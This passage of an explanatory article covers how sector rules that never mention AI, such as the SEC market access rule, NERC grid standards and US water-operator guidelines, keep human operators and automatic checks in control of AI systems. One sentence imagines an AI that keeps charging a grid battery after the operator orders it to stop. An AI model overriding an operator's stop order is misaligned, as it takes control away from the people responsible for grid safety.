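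### Rules that never mention AI

Finance has the most precise legal requirement for a gate. The SEC's market access rule, which Knight Capital broke, requires automatic checks before an order reaches the market, whether a person, an old program or an AI produced the order.

NERC's reliability standards similarly put certified human operators in charge of the main US power grid in real time. Power plants and other grid companies must follow these operators' instructions unless doing so is physically impossible, unsafe or illegal. If an AI kept charging a large battery after the grid operator ordered it to stop, the battery's owner would be breaking the standard, whatever the AI had calculated. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day, far more than the Korean maximum.

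These standards apply to the high-voltage grid and generally not to local distribution lines, where utilities are also adding AI. For water systems, US federal guidelines for state certification programmes call for certified operators to make the decisions about water quality or quantity that affect public health. The guidelines date from 1999, so regulators would have to decide whether an operator who supervises an AI that controls pumps is still making those decisions.

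Park argues that sector-specific rules generally work better than a single AI law, because the harm AI does is often inseparable from the industry's older dangers. The tank example supports this. Requiring every tank to have an independent high-level cut-off would prevent an overflow whether the cause was an AI, a broken timer or a tired operator. It would also avoid disputes about whether the pump controller is a safety component or makes consequential decisions.

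A sector's older rules may not cover problems specific to AI. A certified operator may understand a pump well and have full authority to stop it, but not know that the vendor replaced the AI model overnight. The EU's duties on logging and instructions for use would help, as would a contract requiring the vendor to announce each update. A utility in Europe can write that contract now, a year before the EU duties apply.
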